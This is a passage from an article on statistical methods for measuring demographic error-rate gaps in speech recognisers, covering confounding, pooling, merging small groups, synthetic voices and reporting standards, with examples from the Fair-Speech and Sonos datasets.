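A gap between two large groups can also be misleading. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v2, an older model, had a word error rate of 7.91% for the 272 men and 3.86% for the 321 women. With this many speakers, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the men and women in a test set can differ in more than gender. Veliche and colleagues point out that men supplied many more of the Black speakers' utterances than women did, and Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, 9.52%. Some of the men's extra errors may reflect the larger share of Black speakers among them.

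This is confounding, where a difference that seems due to one label comes from another label correlated with it. A label can confound a comparison only if it is unevenly spread between the groups and also affects error rates. Ethnicity seems to meet both conditions in Fair-Speech.

Two other results look odd. All four systems that Veliche and colleagues tested did worst on people aged 31 to 45, although voices change little in middle age. Three of the four made fewer errors on L2 speakers than on L1 speakers, while most other studies find the opposite. About 81% of the speakers have English as their first language, and this group probably includes nearly all the Black speakers.

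Veliche and colleagues fitted their mixed-effects model with one demographic label at a time, so although they write that it takes confounding factors into account, it still compares all the men with all the women, whatever their ethnicity. They attribute the gender gap to women's tendency to speak in a more standard way. That may contribute, but their model can't separate its effect from that of the ethnic mix.

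### Reanalysing Fair-Speech

Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset to see which gaps remain when the speakers on each side are alike in every other recorded respect. They ran three systems with different training data: Whisper-medium, which learned from transcribed online audio; Wav2vec 2.0, which learned from audiobooks; and XLS-R-En, which learned from speech in 53 languages and then from the English part of Common Voice. A gap that appears with all three is less likely to be a quirk of one system. They then took four steps:

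1. They removed recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, a threshold below which background noise tends to cause errors. Most recordings were above it.
2. They removed speakers and utterances whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, a choice that is open to dispute.
3. They calculated how far each group's error rate was above or below the overall average, without adjusting for anything else. This reproduced the odd results for gender, age and first language.
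4. They compared only combined groups that differed in one label. To isolate age, for example, they could take low-income Black women whose first language is English and compare the age bands within that set. They did the same for the other combinations and tested whether the differences between age bands averaged out to zero.

In the fourth step, the gaps between age bands, between men and women, and between income bands disappeared. Only ethnicity still made a significant difference. Black speakers had higher error rates than otherwise similar speakers, and white speakers had lower ones. The remaining gap is much better evidence of a disadvantage for Black speakers than the unadjusted gap, because age, gender, income and first language can't explain it.

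The disappearance of the gender gap is less convincing because women had much higher error rates than men in some combinations and much lower rates in others. An average gap near zero could therefore hide a real disadvantage for men in one ethnic group.

### How much the ethnic mix can explain

The published counts allow a rough check. With Whisper large-v2, the six ethnic groups other than Black speakers had an average error rate of about 4.0%. The last column shows what the error rates would be if only ethnicity affected errors and every Black speaker were in the group with the higher error rate in each comparison. This gives the largest gaps that the ethnic mix could create by itself.

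| Comparison | Published error rates | Largest gap from ethnic mix alone |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 6.1%, 3.8% | 6.0%, 4.0% |
| Men, women | 7.9%, 3.9% | 7.6%, 4.0% |
| Aged 31–45, all other ages | 7.5%, 4.2% | 7.4%, 4.0% |

For first language, the assumption is probably nearly true, so the ethnic mix alone would produce about the published gap. Ginjala and colleagues, who tested newer systems, also attribute the first-language disadvantage to ethnicity.

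The assumption is false for gender, because some of the Black speakers are women. If 70% of the Black speakers' utterances came from men, the ethnic mix alone would produce error rates of 6.5% for men and 4.9% for women, a ratio of 1.3 compared with the published 2.0. Either men did worse than women within several ethnic groups, or the extra errors came mostly from Black men. The age row fits the second explanation if many of those men were between 31 and 45. The 2020 study of commercial systems also found the highest error rates among Black men. Anyone with the Fair-Speech files could check by calculating the error rate for each combination of ethnicity, gender and age.

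Newer systems show the same pattern. Ginjala and colleagues found that men's error rates on Fair-Speech were 1.5 to 2.4 times women's with the five systems that use large language models. With the most accurate of these, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the error rate was 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women. The ethnic mix could create a gap of at most 6.6% versus 3.1%.

The same systems did about equally well for men and women on Common Voice, with a ratio of at most 1.12, which suggests that the gender gap on Fair-Speech comes from something about the particular men in that dataset. Ginjala and colleagues instead suggest that the gap is an effect of men's voices, which appears in Fair-Speech because its speakers all read the same sentences and is masked in Common Voice by varied sentences. But Fair-Speech participants used their own words, so their sentences vary too. Varied sentences would also be unlikely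 to hide a twofold difference.

### Why L2 speakers seemed to do better

Holding every other label fixed left Herron and colleagues with too few people to reach significant conclusions about most first languages, even after they merged the rarer ones into an "other" group. They stopped holding gender, age and income fixed, since none of these had shown a significant effect, and looked only at first language and ethnicity. They split only the native English speakers by ethnicity, because first language and ethnicity largely overlap among L2 speakers.

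Black native (L1) English speakers had higher error rates than every other group with all three systems. White speakers had the lowest error rates among native speakers, though the difference was not always significant. L2 speakers had lower average error rates than L1 speakers mainly because the L1 average included the Black speakers. When Black L1 speakers were separated out, neither L1 nor L2 speakers had consistently lower error rates.

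The second comparison does not hold gender fixed, so it compares a mostly male group of Black speakers with groups that have more women. Its estimate of the disadvantage for Black speakers may therefore be too large. The finding of a disadvantage still stands, because the stricter comparison found one with gender fixed.

Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, offer another explanation for the L2 advantage. They scored how different each speaker's first language is from English and compared the scores with error rates on six datasets. Error rates generally rose with distance from English, except on Fair-Speech, where they fell for all four systems. Cheng and colleagues then asked four volunteers to listen to 100 Fair-Speech recordings each, half from L1 and half from L2 speakers. The volunteers identified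 the right group 58.8% of the time on average, and only two did significantly better than guessing.

All the Fair-Speech participants live in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the L2 speakers may have come to sound more like Americans. People with strong accents may also be less likely to sign up to record English voice commands. The listening test is small, and its volunteers, who were in Denmark, may be worse than Americans at noticing a slight accent. Still, the two explanations are compatible, since the L2 speakers' accents reduce accuracy only a little and the L1 average includes the group for which the systems are least accurate. Fair-Speech is therefore a poor guide to how well a system recognizes speech with a strong foreign accent.

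### The worst-served combined group

Herron and colleagues also looked for the combined groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Whisper had the highest error rate on a Native Hawaiian group, which surprised them because Native Hawaiian speakers overall had much lower error rates than Black speakers.

Fair-Speech has only 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers, and its labels for age, gender, income and first language divide them into 48 possible combinations. The worst-served group probably has only a few people. When Ginjala and colleagues tested the same Whisper model, Pacific Islander speakers as a whole had an error rate of 4.1%, the second lowest of the seven ethnic groups. One or two people who were hard to transcribe could account for the worst-served group's higher error rate. The minimum size Herron and colleagues set for each group doesn't guard against this,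 because it falls as the observed gap grows.

### A gender gap in Sonos that came from region

Sekkat and colleagues tested for confounding in their data. In the Sonos test portion, men's odds of having a request understood exactly were 1.05 times women's (p = 0.017). When the researchers added dialectal region to the regression, the p-value for gender rose to 0.8.

The Asian and LatinX groups, which had the worst results, supplied 17% of the women's recordings and 13% of the men's. This small imbalance is enough to explain the whole gap between men and women. Compared with the Asian group, the six American regions had about three times the odds of being understood, and the LatinX group had 1.15 times the odds. If men and women from the same region did equally well, these figures would give men 1.05 times women's odds overall, which matches the published result. The original p-value was also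 weak evidence, because the regression did not account for differences between speakers.

Gender makes no difference among speakers from the same region, so region explains the gender gap, but gender can't explain the gaps between regions.

Sekkat and colleagues count a label as a confounder only if adding it changes whether a result is significant, which can miss partial confounding. For example, the Asian group is younger than the others, and the system did better on older speakers. Adding age to the regression reduces the Mid-Atlantic group's odds ratio relative to the Asian group from 3.12 to 2.91, so age accounts for part of the regional gap. Sekkat and colleagues say this in the main text, but in the appendix they report no evidence of confounding because the p-values stayed below 0.05. With thousands of recordings per group, the p-values would stay tiny unless age explained nearly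 all of the gap, so the change in the odds ratio is a better guide.

The results for the 98 speakers with ethnicity labels are harder to interpret. According to the appendix, 42% of the African American speakers' recordings came from the Mid-Atlantic, compared with 15% of the white speakers'. Among these speakers, the Mid-Atlantic was the only region with significantly worse results than the reference region. Region could therefore explain part of the gap between the ethnic groups, or ethnicity could explain the region's poor results. Sekkat and colleagues conclude that region is not a confounder, but their test statistic was 11, just below the threshold of 11.07, so the question remains open.

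### How easily a confounder creates a false gap

Liu, Veliche and Peng also simulated this problem in 2021. As in their simulation of speakers, the two groups had the same true error rate and 5,000 utterances each, but this time all the utterances were independent. Some contained a confounder that raised the expected number of errors by about 11%, as a noisy room might. The researchers varied how often it appeared in each group.

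| Utterances with the confounder (group 1, group 2) | Average ratio of error rates | False gaps, usual method | False gaps, regression including the confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60%, 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70%, 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90%, 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the confounder makes the first group's error rate look only 8% higher, but the usual method finds a significant gap in 83% of runs. The regression finds one in close to the expected 5% of runs.

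Collecting more data reduces errors due to chance but makes this kind of mistake more likely. In the last setting, 500 utterances per group would produce a false gap about 15% of the time, and 50,000 would almost always produce one. A large test set can therefore give a precise estimate of a gap that has nothing to do with the group label.

The regression works in the simulation because the researchers recorded which utterances had the confounder. Real test sets don't record many of the things that affect errors. In an invented example from Herron and colleagues, 1 in 20 men and 1 in 100 women in a test set have Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. The men would have a higher error rate partly because of the disease, and nobody could correct for it without health information. Fair-Speech has no label for dialect, so even a perfect adjustment for its five labels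 would leave the cause of the Black speakers' disadvantage unclear.

### Recording quality and text difficulty

Some confounders, such as background noise, come from the recording rather than the speaker. Herron and colleagues tried to control for noise by removing noisy recordings. Sonos avoids it by using clean recordings made close to the microphone.

Differences in the difficulty of the words can also create a gap. In the Sonos data, the system understood 99% of simple commands, such as changing the volume, but only 76% of requests to play music, which often contain the names of artists and songs. A group that happened to read more music requests would appear to be understood less well. Sekkat and colleagues assume that difficult requests are spread evenly among the speakers, which is plausible because the speakers read from scripts.

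Fair-Speech participants chose their own words, so difficulty could vary more between groups. Herron and colleagues measured the share of words in each transcript that were missing from an English dictionary. The share varied little, and the groups with the highest error rates weren't necessarily those that used the fewest standard words. The measure is only a rough check, because a sentence made entirely of dictionary words can still be hard to transcribe.

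Liu (2026) demonstrated a way to adjust for the text, using spoken questions instead of transcription. A text generator wrote 1,000 simple and 1,000 hard questions, and synthetic voices read them aloud. The female voices read 800 of the hard questions and 200 of the simple ones, and the male voices did the reverse. Liu then drew a random score for each answer, averaging 6 for simple questions and 5 for hard ones, regardless of the speaker's gender. In a plain comparison, answers to the male voices still scored 12% higher.

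To correct this, Liu turned each question into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and added a shortened version of the list to a regression. The ratio of male to female scores fell from 1.124 to between 1.000 and 1.003.

The adjustment is less reliable on real recordings. Liu, Veliche and Peng used a similar method in 2021 on the two test portions of LibriSpeech, where error rates were lower for men on one and for women on the other. Each ratio below is the men's error rate divided by the women's, adjusted for differences between speakers.

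| Study and test portion | Without text adjustment | With text adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, test-clean | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 2021, test-other | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| 2026, test-clean | 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| 2026, test-other | 1.13 | 1.02 |

In the 2021 study, the adjustment removed the gap on test-clean and left most of it on test-other, and in the 2026 study it did the reverse. Both used the same recordings and sentences, so the difference must come from the recogniser or the way each study represented the text. With so few speakers, the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with either pattern.

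Whether to adjust depends on what the test is meant to measure. Herron and colleagues point out that a test in which everyone says similar things can isolate the effect of people's voices, but will underestimate real gaps if some groups normally use words that the system handles badly. Similarly, if people on low incomes tend to have older phones and noisier homes, removing noisy recordings makes the comparison of voices fairer but gives a worse estimate of the service those people get.

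*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes a test in which a speech generator reads the same 120 texts in 24 voices, which combine different genders, age bands and accents. Because the texts are the same, a gap between the voices can't come from the words. However, a system may transcribe an imitated accent more or less accurately than the speech of people who have that accent.

### Matching, regression and exact comparison

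Koenecke and colleagues matched the two groups in their 2020 study, selecting snippets so that both had a similar mix of ages, genders and snippet lengths. Matching is easy to explain, and researchers can do it before they see any error rates, which makes it harder to choose the sample that gives the result they want.

Matching groups on each label separately can leave combinations of labels unbalanced. Suppose one group consists of 25 young men and 25 older women, and the other of 25 older men and 25 young women. In both groups, half the speakers are men and half are young, but no combination of age and gender appears in both. Herron and colleagues criticise the 2020 study for balancing age and gender without considering how the two combine.

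Matching also discards data, as Liu, Veliche and Peng point out, and sometimes no good match exists. Matching the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers in Fair-Speech one-to-one with white speakers would drop at least 107 of the 124 white speakers. If error rates vary by the same amount among speakers in both groups, this would make the confidence interval for the gap about a third wider.

Regression keeps all the speakers and estimates the effect of each label with the others held fixed. A model with all five Fair-Speech labels would need 13 coefficients and a baseline, whereas combining the labels gives 336 groups. Herron and colleagues describe this approach in an appendix but prefer to compare error rates directly because they find that more intuitive.

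The simplest model has few coefficients because it assumes that the ratio between men's and women's error rates is the same in every ethnic group. If only Black men had extra errors, the model would attribute some of them to men in general and some to Black speakers in general, and so underestimate the error rate for Black men. Researchers can add a separate gender effect for each ethnic group, but they need enough speakers to estimate each extra coefficient. The simplest model also predicts error rates for combinations of gender and ethnicity that have no speakers, and readers could mistake these predictions for measurements.

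Exact comparison, the method Herron and colleagues used, makes no such assumption because it compares people who share all their other labels. However, the groups it compares can be very small. If the labels were independent, Fair-Speech would have about 9 Hispanic and 18 white women aged 31 to 45 in the lowest income band, even before splitting them by first language. With a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, a test on these women could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more, compared with 6.5 points for a test on all the Hispanic and white speakers. Averaging over many such comparisons recovers some of the lost precision, but it can't use combinations of labels that occur in only one of the two groups.

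Finer groups therefore reduce confounding but leave fewer speakers in each, a conflict Herron and colleagues call "contradictory incentives". One compromise is to hold fixed only the labels that are likely to matter, as they did when they dropped age, gender and income from the second comparison. But they chose which labels to drop from non-significant results, which is risky with so few speakers. The calculation from the published counts suggests that gender, at least, should have been kept. It is safer to choose labels before looking at the error rates, using evidence from outside the test set, such as phonetic research or results from larger datasets.

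## What can be done with the small groups that exist?

Only recruiting more people fully solves the problem of a small group, but most researchers have to use a test set that someone else has already finished. They can merge groups, leave out unusual speakers, borrow information from larger groups, replace the labels with measurements, generate artificial voices, or withhold the result. Each option has drawbacks, and some can hide the problem that a fairness test is meant to find.

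### Merging groups

Two studies with the same lead author group the speakers in the Sonos data differently. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* keeps all eight dialectal regions and all five age bands. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* merges the six American regions into one "Native" group and the three age bands from 17 to 54 into one adult group. It also drops everyone aged 55 or over, which leaves 951 of the 1,038 speakers. The number of possible combinations of gender, age and dialect falls from 80 to 12, and the average number of speakers per combination rises from about 13 to about 79.

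Merging the large groups makes comparisons with the smallest one only slightly more precise. The Sonos test portion has 32 Asian speakers, and they account for nearly all the uncertainty in such comparisons. Comparing them with all 484 speakers from the six American regions, instead of the 111 from the Mid-Atlantic, makes the confidence interval for the gap only about 9% narrower, if error rates vary equally in both groups.

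The study gives two reasons for merging: voices change little in middle age, and earlier work on Sonos found little difference between American regions or between adult age bands. Saha and colleagues found similar error rates in most American regions and the highest rates in the Latino and Asian groups, which supports the decision on regions. Their results on age support merging less, because speakers aged 42 to 54 had significantly lower error rates than those aged 17 to 28, a difference that a single adult group hides. The study drops the oldest band because it may be unusually mixed. That is true of a band running from 55 to 100, but dropping it also removes all the evidence about older users.

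A merged average may also describe nobody in the group. With Whisper-small, an older model, Ginjala and colleagues found error rates of 14.3% for Fair-Speech's native French speakers and 1.0% for its native Filipino speakers. If a tester merged the two into an "other" group, its error rate would be 7.7% with equal amounts of speech from each, or 11% with three times as much from the French speakers. Herron and colleagues accept an "other" group where the alternative is no usable result, but acknowledge that it marginalises the identities of the people in it.

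Merging small groups into a larger one can hide differences between them. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) compared 19 Asian subgroups of introductory physics students with a single pan-Asian category. On average, a subgroup's score differed from the pan-Asian score by as much as students learned in four or five weeks of a 16-week course.

Merging small groups is easiest to defend when the reason comes from outside the test, such as research on ageing voices, and when the researchers also publish results for the original groups. Similar error rates are a weaker reason, because the test may have had too few speakers to show a difference.

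### Removing extreme speakers

One speaker whom the system barely understands can sharply raise a small group's average error rate. If 16 speakers have a 4% error rate and a 17th has 60%, the group's average is 7.3% instead of 4%. Herron and colleagues removed speakers more than three standard deviations from the mean, arguing that such a person may have an individual characteristic unrelated to the group.

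This rule can miss extreme speakers in small groups. In the example, it removes the extreme speaker, who is 3.9 standard deviations from the group's mean. If a second speaker also had a 60% error rate, the standard deviation would increase so much that each would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The rule would remove neither, and the group's average would rise from 4% to 10.6%. In a group of $n$ people, nobody can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 2.85 for ten people, so the rule can never remove anyone from a group of ten or fewer.

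If testers calculated the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset instead, the rule would remove more people from the groups with the highest error rates, which would make the gaps look smaller.

Extreme errors can also be typical of how a system fails a group. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3, a 2023 model, added 495 unspoken words to its transcripts of 511 recordings of Indian-accented English. About 43% of these additions came from loops in which the model kept repeating a phrase. Added words amounted to 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with 1.0% for American accents and 0.5% for Canadian ones. Deleting the recordings with the worst loops would remove much of the evidence that the system has a particular problem with Indian accents.

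Fair-Speech's public files contain no speaker identifiers, according to *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* therefore treated everyone with the same combination of labels as one person, which produced 146 pseudo-speakers from 593 real people. Removing one pseudo-speaker would delete everyone in the test set with those labels, about four people on average.

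It is safer to remove recordings only for faults unrelated to the system's output, such as a silent file or a wrong transcript. Testers who worry about speakers with extreme error rates can report the median alongside the mean, and the share of speakers with an error rate above, say, 50%. That share estimates how many people the product fails completely.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a group's own noisy error rate and the average for everyone. It pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, and it pulls small groups further than large ones:

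$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's own rate} + (1-w) \times \text{overall average}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of speakers in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of error rates among speakers in the same group, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true error rates between groups. The variance of a group's measured average is $\sigma^2/n$, and the weight is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between groups, $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$. Multiplying the top and bottom by $n/\tau^2$ gives the formula above.

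If $\sigma$ is 15 points and $\tau$ is 3, then $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 25. The 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers in Fair-Speech would get a weight of 17/42, or about 0.40, and the 124 white speakers a weight of 124/149, or about 0.83. Suppose the overall error rate is 5% and each group has a measured rate of 10%. The pooled estimates would be 7.0% for the group of 17 and 9.2% for the group of 124.

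The argument for pulling the estimates toward the average is that an extreme result in a small group is usually partly due to luck. Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for groups of patients who respond differently to a drug. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes a tendency to over-interpret the most extreme subgroups. It also cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that the pulled-in estimates can predict results more accurately than the subgroups' own figures.

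### Tests of pooling on small groups

Pulling every group toward one overall average ignores useful information. A better estimate for older Hispanic women would also draw on the results for other women, other Hispanic speakers and other older people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, do this by choosing the values of $\theta$ that minimise

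$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

- $Z_a$ is the measured error rate of combined group $a$, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of that measurement, so precise groups count more.
- $\phi_a$ describes the group with ones and zeros: one for each label it has, and one for its exact combination of labels.
- $\theta_0$ is a common starting level, and each $\theta_j$ is an adjustment for a label or a combination.
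- $\lambda$ sets the penalty for making adjustments. At zero, every group keeps its measured rate. At a very high value, every group gets the same average.

Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. To test the method, they treated records of 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the truth and drew samples of 5,000. The samples contained 32 combinations of race, age and gender, almost half of which had fewer than 25 patients. The model's estimates were much closer to the truth than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

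They also applied the method to the recordings from the 2020 study of commercial speech recognisers, 4,282 snippets from 105 people. It moved the high error rates of Black men and the low ones of white women toward the average, and moved them further when they first averaged each person's snippets. When they treated the snippets as independent, the combination of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of each (p < 0.001), but they found no significant evidence of such an effect when they averaged by speaker. They caution that 105 people may be too few to show it.

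The gains from pooling depend heavily on having something informative to pool toward. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions each. Pooling toward the overall average alone hardly improved on the separate estimates. Most of the improvement came from extra information, such as the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. With it, the typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9. In a second test, on users' ratings of chatbots, the 95% intervals for the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates shrank from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale.

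A speech test could use similar information, such as how often older recognisers failed on the same recordings. But Kawano and colleagues treat the questions or conversations in their dataset as the whole population, and measure only the uncertainty from grading a sample of them. A fairness test usually scores every recording it has, so its uncertainty comes from the people nobody recorded. Their results therefore don't show how well pooling would work in a fairness test.

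### How pooling can hide a real disadvantage

If a system serves a small group badly, pooling makes the group look more like everyone else. Always publishing the interval, as is usually recommended, helps, but the interval relies on the same assumption as the estimate, which is that very large differences between groups are rare. The table is for a group of 17 speakers, with $\sigma$ at 15 points and $\tau$ at 3, and assumes that the testers know both values.

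| Group's true error rate above the average | Typical pooled estimate | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | over 99% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 74% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17% |

The intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average across groups, but far less often for the groups with the worst error rates. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) warns of the same problem with pooled estimates in AI benchmarks, and says that misunderstanding it could lead to unsupported conclusions.

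Real gaps don't always follow the bell curve that the method assumes. With Whisper large-v2, Black speakers in Fair-Speech had a word error rate of 9.5%, while the six other ethnic groups averaged about 4.0%. The test set has 180 Black speakers, so pooling would change their figure only slightly. If it had only 17 Black speakers, the pooled estimate would be between 6% and 7%.

Testers also have to estimate $\tau$, which is hard with only a few groups. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated variance between ethnic groups for one of Meta's systems on Fair-Speech is zero after subtracting the variation expected by chance. The weight would then be zero for every group, and pooling would give all seven the same error rate. Yet Veliche and colleagues found that the system's error rate for Black speakers differed significantly from its rate for every other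 group.

Pooling can make a badly served group easier or much harder to find, depending on the method. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) simulated clinical trials in which a drug worked for every subgroup except one. The subgroups' own results, without pooling, identified that subgroup 51% of the time. Ridge regression, which pulls every subgroup's estimate toward the overall result, identified it 20% of the time. The lasso, the type of penalty that Herlihy and colleagues use, did so 52% of the time. The figure was 65% for the horseshoe, which shrinks small differences strongly and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, and 66% for averaging over several models.

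Testers should report a small group's own rate and its pooled rate side by side, each with its interval. If the group's own rate is 15% and its pooled rate is 9%, readers can see that the lower figure relies on an assumption about the other groups.

### Measuring speech instead of labelling people

Tiny groups are partly a result of sorting people into categories. Using a continuous measure instead lets every speaker contribute to one estimate. Herron and colleagues suggest speaking rate and dialect density, the number of a dialect's features per word spoken.

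Cheng and colleagues scored how different each first language is from English. Fair-Speech has more than 30 first languages, most with too few speakers to compare, but the score lets all of them contribute to a single slope relating difference from English to word error rate. Across six datasets, a one-unit increase in the score went with a 52% higher expected word error rate, although in Fair-Speech alone the error rate fell as the score rose.

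The score depends only on a speaker's first language, so two native Mandarin speakers get the same value even if one moved to the United States at four and the other at forty. Everyone whose first language is English scores zero, including the Black speakers who had the highest error rates in Fair-Speech.

Error rates can be compared by how people pronounce words. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) uses software that aligns recordings with their transcripts to detect whether a speaker shortened a word, for example by dropping the last consonant of "test" or saying "workin'" for "working". A mixed-effects model then compares error rates for the shortened and full pronunciations. It gives each speaker and each word its own baseline and lets the effect of shortening vary across speakers and words. Because one person can supply both pronunciations, the comparison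 can be made within speakers, which mostly cancels out the differences between people that make small groups so hard to compare.

Detecting the features by hand is slow. Software is faster, but it may make more mistakes on the dialects that speech recognisers also handle badly. Testers still need ethnicity labels to check for discrimination.

### Letting software find the groups

Software can also group speakers without any labels. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that represents a voice, and people with similar voices have similar lists. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used embeddings to group users of Amazon's Alexa and compared the results with groups based on geography and demographics. They gave underrepresented groups more weight in training and added each speaker's group to the model's input, which narrowed the gap between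 the best- and worst-served groups without reducing overall accuracy.

This approach scales to millions of users, but it can't replace every demographic label. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* tested whether simple classifiers could recover speakers' labels from the internal representations of speech models. On Fair-Speech, the classifiers barely detected ethnicity with some models and failed with others, and they could not consistently detect income. At first they also learned to recognise individual speakers instead of groups, so the researchers added a step to prevent this.

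Automatic groups can be hard to interpret as well. A cluster might consist of people with a particular accent or a particular microphone. If testers form many clusters and report the worst one, part of its high error rate will be due to chance. They can avoid this by using half of the speakers to find the worst cluster and the other half to measure its error rate, but that again requires many speakers.

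Privacy rules may also prohibit the method. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a 2023 study of unsupervised clustering, reports that the researchers were not allowed to extract speaker embeddings from voice-assistant recordings or to use ZIP codes.

### Synthetic voices

A speech generator can vary one trait of a voice while the words stay the same. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* combined 120 texts, 24 voices and ten speaking styles to make 28,800 recordings. On recordings from this set, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of questions about the content for the General American voices and 88.1% for the Mandarin-accented ones.

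The researchers checked their results against 60 hours of real speech. The synthetic voices ranked ten speech models in nearly the same order as the real recordings did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For differences between groups, the correlation was 0.86. Rank correlation measures only order, so a synthetic test could get the order right and still make every gap half its real size.

There are reasons to expect gaps measured on synthetic speech to be too small. The researchers checked each recording by transcribing it, and regenerated the 3.1% in which more than 5% of the words were wrong. This catches garbled audio, but it also replaces recordings with accents that a recogniser transcribes badly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 people with heavily accented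 Mandarin and 20 with standard Mandarin. The 67 listeners thought the clones of accented speakers sounded less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers did. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers. A recogniser might also make fewer errors on the clones, although Yang and colleagues did not test one.

Changing only one trait is also hard. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* points out that software that converts one voice into another also alters rhythm and speaking rate. Conventional conversion leaves the accent unchanged, so it can't be used to test the effect of an accent.

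The number of recordings is an even poorer guide to the number of speakers when the voices are synthetic. The 28,800 recordings come from 24 voices, six for each accent, and a single generator produced them all. A generator could produce a thousand voices for older Hispanic women, but they would vary only as much as its training data and design allow. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic accents may not capture the full diversity of real speakers. Synthetic voices are therefore best for finding out which features of a voice cause errors, and they can't supply the missing error rate for a group.

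### Withholding a figure or publishing it with a wide interval

Many statistical agencies do not publish results for very small groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement, reports a group's average only if the group has at least 62 students, according to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026).

The same rule would remove three of the 18 groups in Fair-Speech: Middle Eastern or North African speakers (17), Pacific Islander speakers (22) and people earning over $100,000 (41). The Hispanic group, with 63 speakers, would narrowly remain. In the Sonos test portion, the rule would remove New England, everyone aged 55 and over, and the Asian and LatinX groups. The system tested in the Sonos paper performed worst for the Asian and LatinX groups, so the results would show only the smaller gaps between native speakers.

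A threshold also gives companies a reason to recruit too few people from a group whose results might embarrass them. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* points out that withholding results in schools makes it harder to identify disparities, monitor progress and allocate resources.

Withholding a small group's figure protects people's privacy and prevents misquotation, and some intervals are too wide to be useful. If a group has two speakers with error rates of 4% and 6%, the average is 5%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from −8% to 18%. With five speakers, the interval is usually much narrower, because the multiplier in the formula falls from 12.7 to 2.8.

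Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 5.1% for the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers. If the standard deviation between speakers is 5 points, the 95% interval is about 2.7% to 7.5%. Seventeen speakers are therefore too few to rank the group against others, but enough to show that an error rate of 15% is very unlikely.

A reasonable rule would be to publish the number of speakers for every group, however small, and an error rate with its interval for every group with at least five or ten speakers. The exact cut-off depends on privacy as much as statistics. Headline figures could have a higher threshold, so that a group of 17 speakers can appear in the table without affecting the reported gap between the best and worst groups. Both thresholds should count speakers rather than utterances.

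### A minimum report for each group

The table lists the information a reader needs to judge a group's error rate, and what is public for the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers in Fair-Speech.

| Item | What to publish | Public for the 17 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | The number of people | 17 |
| Utterances | The total, and the lowest and highest number per person | 749 in total, no range |
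| Per-speaker spread | The average and standard deviation of speakers' own error rates, and the number of people above 50% | Only a pooled rate for each system |
| Interval | A 95% interval that treats each speaker as one unit, and the method used | Intervals for ratios to other groups, for one of Meta's systems |
| Combined-group counts | The number of speakers for each pair of labels | A chart of utterances by gender, no counts of people |
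| Exclusions | The people and recordings removed, by group and reason | The reason for leaving out people over 65 and non-binary speakers, but no numbers |

When very few people share a pair of labels, the table could print "fewer than five" to protect them. Meta could let anyone calculate most of the missing items by adding an anonymous number for each speaker to the Fair-Speech files, as the Sonos files already do. Until then, outside researchers can't calculate a true per-speaker average for any group in the dataset, or resample its real speakers to get an interval.
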